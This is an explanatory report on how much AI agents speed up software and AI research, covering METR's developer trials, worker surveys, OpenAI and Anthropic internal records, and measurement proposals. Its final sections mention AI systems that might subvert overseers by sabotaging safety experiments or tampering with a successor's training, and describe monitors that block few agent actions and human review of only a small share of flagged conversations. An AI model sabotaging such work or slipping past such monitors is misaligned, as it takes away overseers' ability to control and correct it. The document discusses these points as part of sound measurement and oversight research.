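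Researchers often call these trials uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement, which the evidence does not always show.

### Time, output and value

Some trials measure how long people take to do the same task. In an early trial of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as people type, developers who had it wrote a small web server 56% faster. Others measure output over a longer period. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, developers completed 26% more tasks with AI, and the less experienced gained more. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reviews both results, which predate modern coding agents.

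A 26% rise in completed tasks may be more or less than a 26% rise in useful work, since AI also changes which tasks people take on. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, therefore define three kinds of uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster people could do their pre-AI work with AI.
- Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer their present work would take without AI.
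- Uplift in value is how many times more valuable their work is, for the same hours.

Let *t* be the hours that one task of a given kind takes and *x* the number of such tasks people do, with 0 for before AI and 1 for with AI. Then

uplift on old tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₀ ÷ Σ *t*₁*x*₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ *t*₀*x*₁ ÷ Σ *t*₁*x*₁

Take a hypothetical researcher with a 40-hour week, who can run experiments or build dashboards for looking at data.

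| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per week before AI | Number per week with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 10 | 8 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Dashboards | 20 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The old week's work would take 32 hours with AI, so uplift on old tasks is 1.25. The new week's work would take 125 hours without AI, so uplift on new tasks is 3.1. If the four dashboards together are worth as much as one experiment, the week's value rises from 4 to 5.5 experiments, an uplift in value of about 1.4.

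Cunningham and Whitfill prove that uplift in value lies between the other two if people divide their time as well as they can and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. With AI, the researcher could have done 1.25 times as much of everything in the old week, so the new week they chose must be worth at least 1.25 times the old one. Without AI, they could have done 1/3.1 as much of everything in the new week but chose the old week instead, so the new week is worth at most 3.1 times the old one.

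The gap can be enormous for what Cunningham and Whitfill call Cadillac tasks, which people would never have done by hand but do in large numbers once AI makes them quick. One of the two authors started building personal apps with Anthropic's Claude Code once it could produce a working app in one go. Work that would have taken months now takes minutes, but he had built almost no personal software before, which suggests he didn't value it much.

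Counts of output have a similar weakness. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), Demirer and colleagues found that developers using AI tools had smaller gains in projects and releases than in commits, the individual changes that developers save as they work. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), Wittig and Mailach reviewed the research on coding assistants and counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, of which a typical study uses only five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

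### METR's trial of early 2025

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from mature projects they already worked on. For each task, METR chose at random whether the developer could use AI. The tools included the AI code editor Cursor Pro and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current ones.

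Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI than without it. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, so the tasks took about 56% longer than they had forecast. Afterwards they still thought AI had made them about 20% faster. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

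People sometimes underestimate the benefit. In the Copilot trial with the web server, developers with the tool guessed that it had raised their productivity by about 35%, but they had been 56% faster. Self-reports thus seem unreliable in both directions, and subtracting 40 percentage points from every one would be a mistake.

Becker and colleagues, who ran the trial for METR, checked 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and so used it where it did not help. They knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add, and the projects were large and complex. The AI's code was often not good enough to keep, and the AI lacked knowledge of each project's unwritten practices. Webull, a brokerage that relayed *Fortune*'s coverage, adds that developers had to write prompts, wait for results and debug them. Becker and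 colleagues found no sign that the slowdown came from developers breaking the rules on AI use or dropping tasks selectively.

The same trial shows how misleading it can be to measure productivity by lines of code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, looked at ten of the developers who had completed tasks under both conditions. Their finished work contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. If that estimate held for the whole trial, developers wrote about 50% more lines per hour with AI while taking 19% longer to finish. Some of the extra code, such as additional tests, may have been useful.

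The trial is weak evidence about the speed of work today, because the tools have changed so much. Its evidence about perception is still more relevant, since people still have to guess how long they would have taken without AI.

### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects, some of which were smaller and less mature. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. As before, they described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

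METR (2026) reported these estimates for the two experiments. A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

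Both late-2025 intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates suggest, because the experiment tended to miss the people and tasks that benefited most.

More developers than before refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

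Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. With AI, seven of them take 9.5 hours and the other three take one hour. If the developer submits only the seven, a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%, even though the saving over all ten is about 30%. Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it only makes the two groups comparable within the tasks people submit.

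Agents also made time hard to record. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting can't clearly say how long the first task took. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others reported that the quality of the finished work differed depending on whether AI was allowed. METR judged these problems less serious than the missing developers and tasks, but called the overall result an unreliable signal and began redesigning the study.

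METR published the data, and the blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for kinds of task with larger gains. TFD used what appears to be METR's own method, which fits the equation

log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × log(time forecast without AI) + *d* × AI

where AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The forecast, which the developer makes before the random draw, accounts for some tasks simply being longer than others. The number of interest is *d*, because e^*d* is the ratio of time with AI to time without it.

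TFD found a 6% speedup over the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer with the largest estimated gain was 25% faster. These differences are suggestive at best. TFD gives no measure of their uncertainty, and the one-hour cut-off was chosen after some experimentation, with a preference for cut-offs that produced a larger contrast. A cut-off based on predicted hours saved also tends to select long tasks, so task length may explain part of the difference. The 25% figure is the highest of several dozen estimates, so it is probably partly due to luck.

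TFD then estimated a speedup of about 20% if half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and the missing ones resembled those with the highest gains in the data. But the tasks that developers held back may be quite unlike any they submitted. Going from 20 hours to two, for example, is a tenfold gain, far larger than any TFD could observe. So the data can neither rule out nor establish a speedup well above 20% across all of these developers' work.

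### What technical workers report

If people won't work without AI, researchers can instead ask them how much it helps. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 founders or managers. Half of all respondents regularly used Claude Code.

Earlier surveys mostly asked about speed. METR also asked, in three ways, about value, meaning whatever the worker, their team or their bosses would find valuable. One version asked how many months the worker would have needed without AI to deliver last month's work, or something equally valuable. Another asked how many copies of the worker, with the same skills but no AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. The third asked what fraction of the value the worker would have produced without AI.

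The median answers to the three questions about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, while the median answer about speed was 3 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because people use some of the time they save for less important work, like the dashboards in the example above. When asked about three dates with the same wording, the median worker put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

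The survey's figure for March 2025 covers a month when METR's first trial was running, and developers in that trial were slower with AI. Both results could be right, because the survey covers different people doing different kinds of work. But the trial's developers would have given a similar answer about themselves, and they would have been wrong.

METR found other signs of exaggeration. Seven people answered 10 times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both claims were too high. Two more described agents doing things that METR found hard to believe. A fifth person's agents did seem to produce an impressive amount of work, though probably not ten times the value. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more careful, or they may have overreacted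 to it.

The answers also depended on how the question was worded. A worker who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it produces half as much value per month without it, so asking about months and asking about fractions should give roughly the same result, but the answers differed noticeably. This shows that many people lack a firm idea of the number, though not which wording gets closer to the truth.

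The sample was not representative either. METR found people through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. People enthusiastic about AI may have been more willing to answer. For similar reasons, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

Even so, METR does not consider an average gain of 2 times implausible. The rise from 1.3 to 2 may be more reliable than either figure, if people exaggerate by about the same proportion for both dates. But they gave both answers at the same time, so the reported rise depends on their memory of what AI was like a year earlier.

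### Trials on machine-learning work

Two trials from 2026 tested tasks much closer to AI research. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the task was to reproduce a chosen result from a published paper using its code and data. This involves installing software, finding the right script, fixing whatever is broken and comparing the output with the published result. The 20 papers came from machine learning and the social sciences, and the machine-learning papers had won awards at major conferences.

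Five authors took part. Each attempted ten papers, five by hand and five with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4, with a limit of three hours per paper. Working by hand took 2.11 times as long as working with the agent. The real speedup was probably larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions ran out of time and none of the 25 agent sessions did.

In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, it completed the reproduction by itself once the participant had started it. The trial measured how long each session lasted, so it may understate the labour saved, since a person could do other work while the agent ran. Participants thought the agent had helped with setting up the software in all 25 sessions and with running the code in 23. On four papers, the agent fully resolved problems with missing or broken files that the people working by hand had failed to solve.

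The trial had few participants, who had designed it themselves and knew when they were using AI. It also had no verified correct answers beyond the numbers in the papers, so it measured how fast people finished but not whether they were right. That matters because an agent that reaches a plausible number by a faulty method hasn't saved a researcher any time.

In a November 2026 experiment, METR gave every participant the same problem, which was to make a fine-tuning script run faster (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually for a particular purpose. Each participant had eight hours of active working time and used one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, which METR assigned at random.

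Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This is the gain from a better model, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger. The design avoids the main problems of the 2025 follow-up because participants don't have to give up AI, they can't hold back tasks, and the measured time includes only their own work. But it was only a pilot, and making a script faster is the easily tested kind of work where agents help most.

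A better model made much less difference to ordinary software developers in mid-2026. On 12 June, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their output before and during the interruption. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), the rate at which projects accepted their changes barely moved. Hua also found no reliable rise after five model upgrades during the year, but a much larger increase after developers first started using a coding agent.

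Hua's result is compatible with METR's. Opus 4.8 is a newer model than the one in METR's pilot, so developers lost less by going back to it. Two and a half weeks is also a short time for a change in coding speed to affect what a project accepts, and nobody assigned the models at random. But the contrast is what one would expect if human review limits how much code projects accept, because a better model would then produce code faster without getting more of it accepted.

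### How far the results carry over to AI research

AI research differs from the software work in METR's first trial in ways that probably favour AI. The developers in that trial worked on large projects they knew very well, and had to meet those projects' standards. A researcher's prototype may be a few hundred lines of throwaway code written with unfamiliar tools, so an agent can help more and untidy code does less harm. This is less true of a laboratory's main training code, which is large, and where a subtle mistake can ruin an expensive run.

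Research results can also be harder to check. *The Customer Is the Builder* mentions a physicist supervising a coding agent who noticed that a calculation was physically invalid even though it passed its numerical tests. Researchers often run an experiment because nobody knows what the answer should be, so passing tests is weaker evidence that the code is right than in ordinary software development, where the developer usually knows what the program should do. A trial that measures only the time until the code runs will miss the time spent finding such errors later and the harm from those never found.

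The measured gains also apply to only part of the job. Kwa asked people what share of a researcher's time went to coding before AI, and they typically answered about half. If AI made that half 2.11 times faster, as in the reproduction trial, and the rest no faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.36. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and everything else, the speedup would be 1.45. If AI also made the other half 1.3 times faster, Amdahl's law would give 1.6. None of these trials measured that other half, which includes choosing experiments and deciding what their results mean.

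## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal records show

The trials tested a few kinds of task, most with a clear endpoint. AI companies' own records cover whatever their researchers give to agents, including some of the work the trials left out. OpenAI published such records in September and November 2026, and Anthropic did so in June and September. These records have no comparison group, because agents are now part of ordinary work at both companies and neither randomly assigned some researchers to work without them.

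### Which tasks researchers hand over

At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. The median for October was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), and Udinmwen reports bills of up to $23,000 a day. In these figures, "researcher" means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

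OpenAI also adds up how long its agents run, counting every eight hours as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the hours people worked. By mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and in October it was 5.7 per researcher. These numbers are a poor guide to how much work gets done, because eight hours spent on a dead end count the same as eight hours spent fixing a serious bug.

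OpenAI sorted the agents' output into the six phases of Epoch AI's task list and measured it in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model writes. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

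Token counts overstate some kinds of work. A decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the code for the project may run to thousands of lines. An earlier study by OpenAI and three universities compared use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with use of the ChatGPT chatbot. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens for OpenAI's own staff, but this doesn't mean that it provided 99.8% of the useful help. Similarly, even if agents wrote every planning memo at the company, planning might still be a small share of tokens. But OpenAI also reports that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, so the low figure for planning is probably not just a result of measuring work in tokens.

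The growth in technical help from agents is easier to confirm, because other people used to provide that help. OpenAI's researchers have been posting fewer requests in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for help. As far as OpenAI knows, the requests have not moved to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Better documentation or more stable software could explain some of this, but the decline is still good evidence that agents have taken over a real task, since researchers who were still stuck would presumably keep asking.

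In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, an employee describes the same change with some regret. Colleagues used to rely on each other for small favours, such as help getting a script running. Asking Claude is faster and leaves no favour to return, but the employee calls each such request "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Anthropic describes in detail how Claude fixed one fault. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster with very little explanation. Claude went through the running jobs and tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic thinks it would normally take two or three days.

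Claude had an advantage in that case because it could try a change and see whether the jobs still crashed. Much of the work that has moved to agents gives this kind of feedback, such as whether code runs or a stalled training job resumes. A researcher deciding whether to give sparse attention another month of chip time doesn't get that feedback.

### How often agents succeed

OpenAI estimates how often agents finish delegated research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these figures from the November report.

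| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI explained in September how it had produced similar figures for January to July. It used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that examines what happened after a researcher's request and decides whether the agent given the request succeeded. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need, as a stand-in for difficulty. It counted only tasks whose real outcome the classifier could find, and left out those the classifier marked as uncertain. It also dropped any point on its graph with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

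Leaving out the uncertain sessions could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers start 100 sessions, of which 70 have a clear outcome and 32 of those succeed. The reported success rate would be 46%, but the true rate would be 32% if all 30 uncertain sessions failed and 62% if they all succeeded. The uncertain sessions are also unlikely to be a random sample. A debugging task often ends with a passing test, while a discussion about which hypothesis to pursue may produce nothing that can be scored. The published rates are therefore probably more representative of checkable work than of research as a whole.

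A rising success rate doesn't prove that the agents improved either, because researchers also learn what to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of one kind of task and 10% of another. If a fifth of the delegated tasks are of the first kind, the overall rate is 22%. If three fifths are, the same agents succeed 46% of the time. The Rundown AI notes that the task mix did change, so better models and better choices could both have contributed. However, the mix may have shifted toward harder tasks. OpenAI found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks than before, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement.

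The unaided rate also leaves out tasks that an agent completes after a hint. Over the six months to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. If a researcher spends five minutes correcting an agent's plan and the agent then does six hours' worth of work, the researcher saves nearly six hours, but the task doesn't count as an unaided success.

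In Anthropic's records, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In these tasks, the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions and counted one as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. This success rate is higher than OpenAI's, but it doesn't show that Claude was better than OpenAI's agents, because Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI groups them by length, and an open-ended task can be short.

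Both companies use AI as the judge, and an AI judge can miss the same things as the agent. For example, the agent and the judge can both miss a bug that produces wrong numbers without an error message. If the user doesn't notice it either, nobody corrects the agent, and the session may look like a success.

### What the success rates mean for time saved

Success rates vary more by kind of work than by task length. OpenAI's were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference code. The checking formula from earlier, 1 ÷ (*c* + 1 − *p*), converts these rates into speedups, where *p* is the success rate and *c* is the time needed to check the work relative to the time needed to do it by hand.

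| Work | *p* | *c* = 5% | *c* = 10% | *c* = 25% | *c* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| All 2-to-4-hour tasks, October | 46% | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.96 |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

On these assumptions, agents make monitoring two to four times faster if checks are fairly quick, and barely help with inference code. If checking takes more than a quarter of the original time, writing inference code by hand would be faster.

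But *c* is probably quite different for the two jobs. An engineer can easily confirm that a stalled run has restarted, but confirming that an agent missed nothing during a quiet night means reading the logs, which was the original job. Engineers are unlikely to do this every morning, so they save more time than the formula implies but catch fewer mistakes. Inference code is better suited to automatic tests, because it should produce the same output as before while using less time or memory. If a test takes 5% of the manual time and an agent can keep trying, with the same chance of success each time, the work goes five times faster even at a 25% success rate. The assumption of an equal chance on every attempt may be wrong, because OpenAI's average would be the same if a quarter of the tasks always succeeded and the rest never did.

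These rates can also replace some of the guesses in the hypothetical 100-hour project, which assumed that AI made coding ten times faster and monitoring five times faster. If all the coding went like OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, with checks that take a tenth of the manual time, the 50 hours of coding would fall to 32 instead of 5. If monitoring succeeded 79% of the time, with checks that take 5% of the manual time, its 15 hours would fall to 3.9. The whole project would then take about 63 hours, a speedup of 1.6 times instead of 2.8.

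The true figure for a project like this is probably higher than 1.6, because agents succeed more often at the shorter tasks that make up much of coding, and because the formula assigns no value to failed attempts. Even so, a laboratory where agents run for several times as many hours as people work could quite easily have a speedup of less than 2.

### Counting code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines that reached production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. The remaining code includes automatically generated files as well as handwritten code.

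In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The article's opening gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025, which is slightly different because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Anthropic's engineers probably use more code per project than they did before AI, either because they write code to save other effort or because AI produces longer code for the same job. People typically told Kwa that coding took half of their working time before AI. If that were true of the engineers, and every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, they could at most double their projects and their code, even if coding took no time. A reader pointed out this limit in a discussion of Kwa's article on what the eightfold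 figure implies. The engineers' code output has risen far more than that, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. With fixed proportions, an eightfold rise would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven eighths of their time.

The elasticity of substitution makes it possible to estimate how much these explanations matter. Suppose AI makes coding *a* times faster. A team that divides its time well will then use *a*^σ times as much code for each unit of other work, by the definition of the elasticity σ. If coding took half the time before, total code output rises by a factor of

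2*a*^σ ÷ (1 + *a*^(σ−1))

Setting this equal to 8 gives the speedup in coding, and Jones's formula then gives the speedup in the whole job. The last two columns of the table adjust for code being longer when developers use AI. Kwa estimated that, for ten of the 16 developers in METR's first trial, finished tasks contained about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI. If the same was true at Anthropic, engineers merged about 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for the extra length.

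| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup for 8 times the code | Speedup of the whole job | Coding speedup for 4.4 times the code | Speedup of the whole job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | None | Impossible | None |
| 0.25 | 270 | 2.5 | 31 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

The whole job speeds up by a factor of between 2.1 and 2.8 in every possible case, even though the speedup in coding varies enormously. This calculation covers only engineers' labour, not compute. The correction for wordier code is based on that small group and on early-2025 tools, so the true correction could be much larger, which would lower the speedup further. According to a guess in a post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, engineers become less than twice as productive even if AI writes 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate lots of very low-value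 code.

Activity in public code repositories has risen similarly. GitHub, where most open-source developers store their work, recorded roughly one billion commits in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate, but software is probably not improving 14 times as fast.

The quality of AI-written code could help or hinder research. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equally good by mid-2026, though not all of them agree. As the volume of code has grown, human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. This makes human review less burdensome, but in a retrospective test Anthropic found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

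### What the staff report

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The question was about the kinds of project they would have been working on anyway, so the estimate roughly reflects the gain on old tasks and excludes tools they would never have built by hand.

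Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR's trial had shown that developers overestimate it. METR criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey, the one in the February risk report, for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. The median of 4 is also higher than the estimate from lines of code, and twice the top of the range that technical workers gave when METR asked them about value.

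OpenAI gave 101 people a hypothetical choice between staff and AI agents. The median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI. If 40% is the most they would give up, a team of six with the agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them. Assuming that a team's output is proportional to its size, each remaining person would then be about 1.7 times as valuable as before.

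That assumption is generous, because people on a large team get in each other's way. If output rises only with the square root of headcount, for example, losing 40% of the team reduces output by 23%, and the agents make the team about 1.3 times as productive. The respondents may also have been thinking of colleagues they could spare. On the other hand, anyone who imagined falling back on older agents, instead of doing everything by hand, would have undervalued AI. The question has people weigh AI against something they know well, but their answers still depend on a guess about what would happen without AI.

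In OpenAI's interviews, the same researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor material that AI produces in bulk. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

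An Anthropic employee said that on good days everything is automated, but on days when everything breaks, they realise that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The researcher who told Owen in 2024 that writing code is part of understanding a problem had a similar concern. Neither company's usage figures would show this loss of understanding, because an engineer who no longer understands a system can keep merging code until something fails.

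### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from samples of internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and arranged them in a tree of 542 groups, with 378 narrow categories at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model used the findings to rate the task on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

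Anthropic combines the ratings by weighting each task by the time people spend working on it, so a job that takes up many people's days counts for more than one that takes an hour a month. The results for August 2026 were as follows.

| Level of automation | Share of AI R&D work |
|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | 0% |
| 4, leads | About 26% |
| 3, collaborates, or higher | Over 90% |

Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. A person still supervises the work that Claude "leads." In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

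The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is partly due to how the scale works. A task counts as led only once it passes a threshold. If many tasks are just below the threshold, a modest improvement in the model, or a manager's decision to let engineers approve whole plans instead of single steps, can move them all past it at once, though this may save little time. Over 90% of the work is already at level 3, so the share of led tasks could rise much further without a dramatic change in what Claude can do.

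The index doesn't convert directly into a speedup, but a hypothetical calculation shows which kind of work matters most. Suppose Claude makes the work it leads five times faster, the collaborative work at level 3 (roughly 64% of the total) twice as fast, and the remaining 10% no faster. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup would be 2.1 times. If the work Claude leads took no human time at all, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.4 times. If instead the collaborative work went three times faster, it would be 2.7 times. For now, everyday collaboration between researchers and agents probably matters more than the tasks Claude leads.

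People spend fewer hours on a task once AI takes it over, so an index that weights tasks by current working hours gives less weight to the tasks AI does best. The index could level off at a laboratory where automation is advancing quickly, because the remaining human hours go to what AI can't do. Weights from before AI would avoid this, but they would leave out new kinds of work, such as supervising agents.

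Claude may also underestimate the human part when it judges its own contribution, because work records and chat messages show much of what agents did but much less of a researcher's thinking over lunch. The value of the index depends on how closely Claude's ratings match those of the people who do the work.

### From activity to progress

Agent hours, tokens, merged lines and experiments measure activity. They would measure progress only if the average hour or experiment stayed as useful as before, which is unlikely when they become so much cheaper. In the discussion of Kwa's article, one participant gives the example of a team that can now test product ideas faster but finds good ones about as often as before. Similarly, Anthropic's staff produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

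Activity can also rise for other reasons. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025, as use of Codex grew. But OpenAI points out that its computing power also grew a lot over that period. More chips would have allowed more experiments even without agents. Tom's Hardware raises the same objection to Anthropic's June article, which doesn't separate the recent improvement due to AI's help from that due to extra compute, more data and human-led research.

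For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The historical period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to a summary by Globaia.

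METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speedup. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. AI helped mainly by assisting researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

The same company thus had 8 times the code per engineer, a median staff estimate of 4 times the output, and roughly 1.9 times the rate of improvement. These figures cover different months and groups of people, so they aren't directly comparable. But the gap between code per engineer and the rate of improvement is what one would expect if much of the extra code has little value and other parts of the work have not sped up as much.

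METR's estimate also has weaknesses. Nobody can run the same year again without AI, so the 80% is a judgement based on interviews and on ruling out rival explanations. METR's access was brief. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic provided its internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. Progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to vaguer ones. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing it as confidential information that could help other developers, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR could still publish its main conclusions and accepts no payment for such work, so its estimate deserves more weight than the companies' own figures.

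Epoch AI did a narrower but more open check using the repository for OpenAI's Codex, which anyone can read. For each change that OpenAI accepted, three leading AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce it alone and without AI. On a small but growing fraction of the days when someone contributed, that person's changes would have taken more than 24 hours to reproduce. No engineer could do that in a day unaided, which is good evidence that AI helps. But this method measures uplift on new tasks, counting each dashboard, for example, as the full time needed to build it by hand, so it tends to exaggerate the value of the work.

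### Proposals for better measurements

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that capability tests may not reflect how much AI research companies actually automate or what the effects are. They propose that companies track measures such as capital's share of spending on AI research, how researchers divide their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. They include the last because automated research could weaken oversight. For example, according to the paper's shorter summary, an AI system might sabotage a safety experiment or tamper with the training of its successor.

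Capital's share of the research budget, the part spent on machines, could help show whether AI is taking over new tasks, which lines of code can't show. In Jones's model, machines speed up research a little by getting better at the tasks they already do, and a lot by taking over more human tasks. With an elasticity below 1, getting better at existing tasks lowers capital's share, because the same work gets cheaper, while taking over new tasks raises it. A rising share would therefore suggest that AI is taking over new tasks, but it could also come from buying more chips for bigger training runs, as all the leading laboratories are doing. Figures that separate spending on agents from spending on experiments and training would remove this ambiguity.

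How researchers spend their time is also useful evidence. If agents have made coding faster, researchers should be spending more of their time on planning, checking and analysis. If they still spend as long on code as before, they may be writing more of it without making discoveries any faster. In November, OpenAI reported on both researchers' time and the use of agents relative to labour costs. It also included an index of its models' capabilities as a measure of output.

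Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how each laboratory divides its computing power. Its own oversight figures suggest that people can look at very little of the agents' work. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that a real-time monitor had blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. These checks are meant to detect dangerous behaviour rather than bad research, but people verifying the quality of the agents' work would face the same volume.

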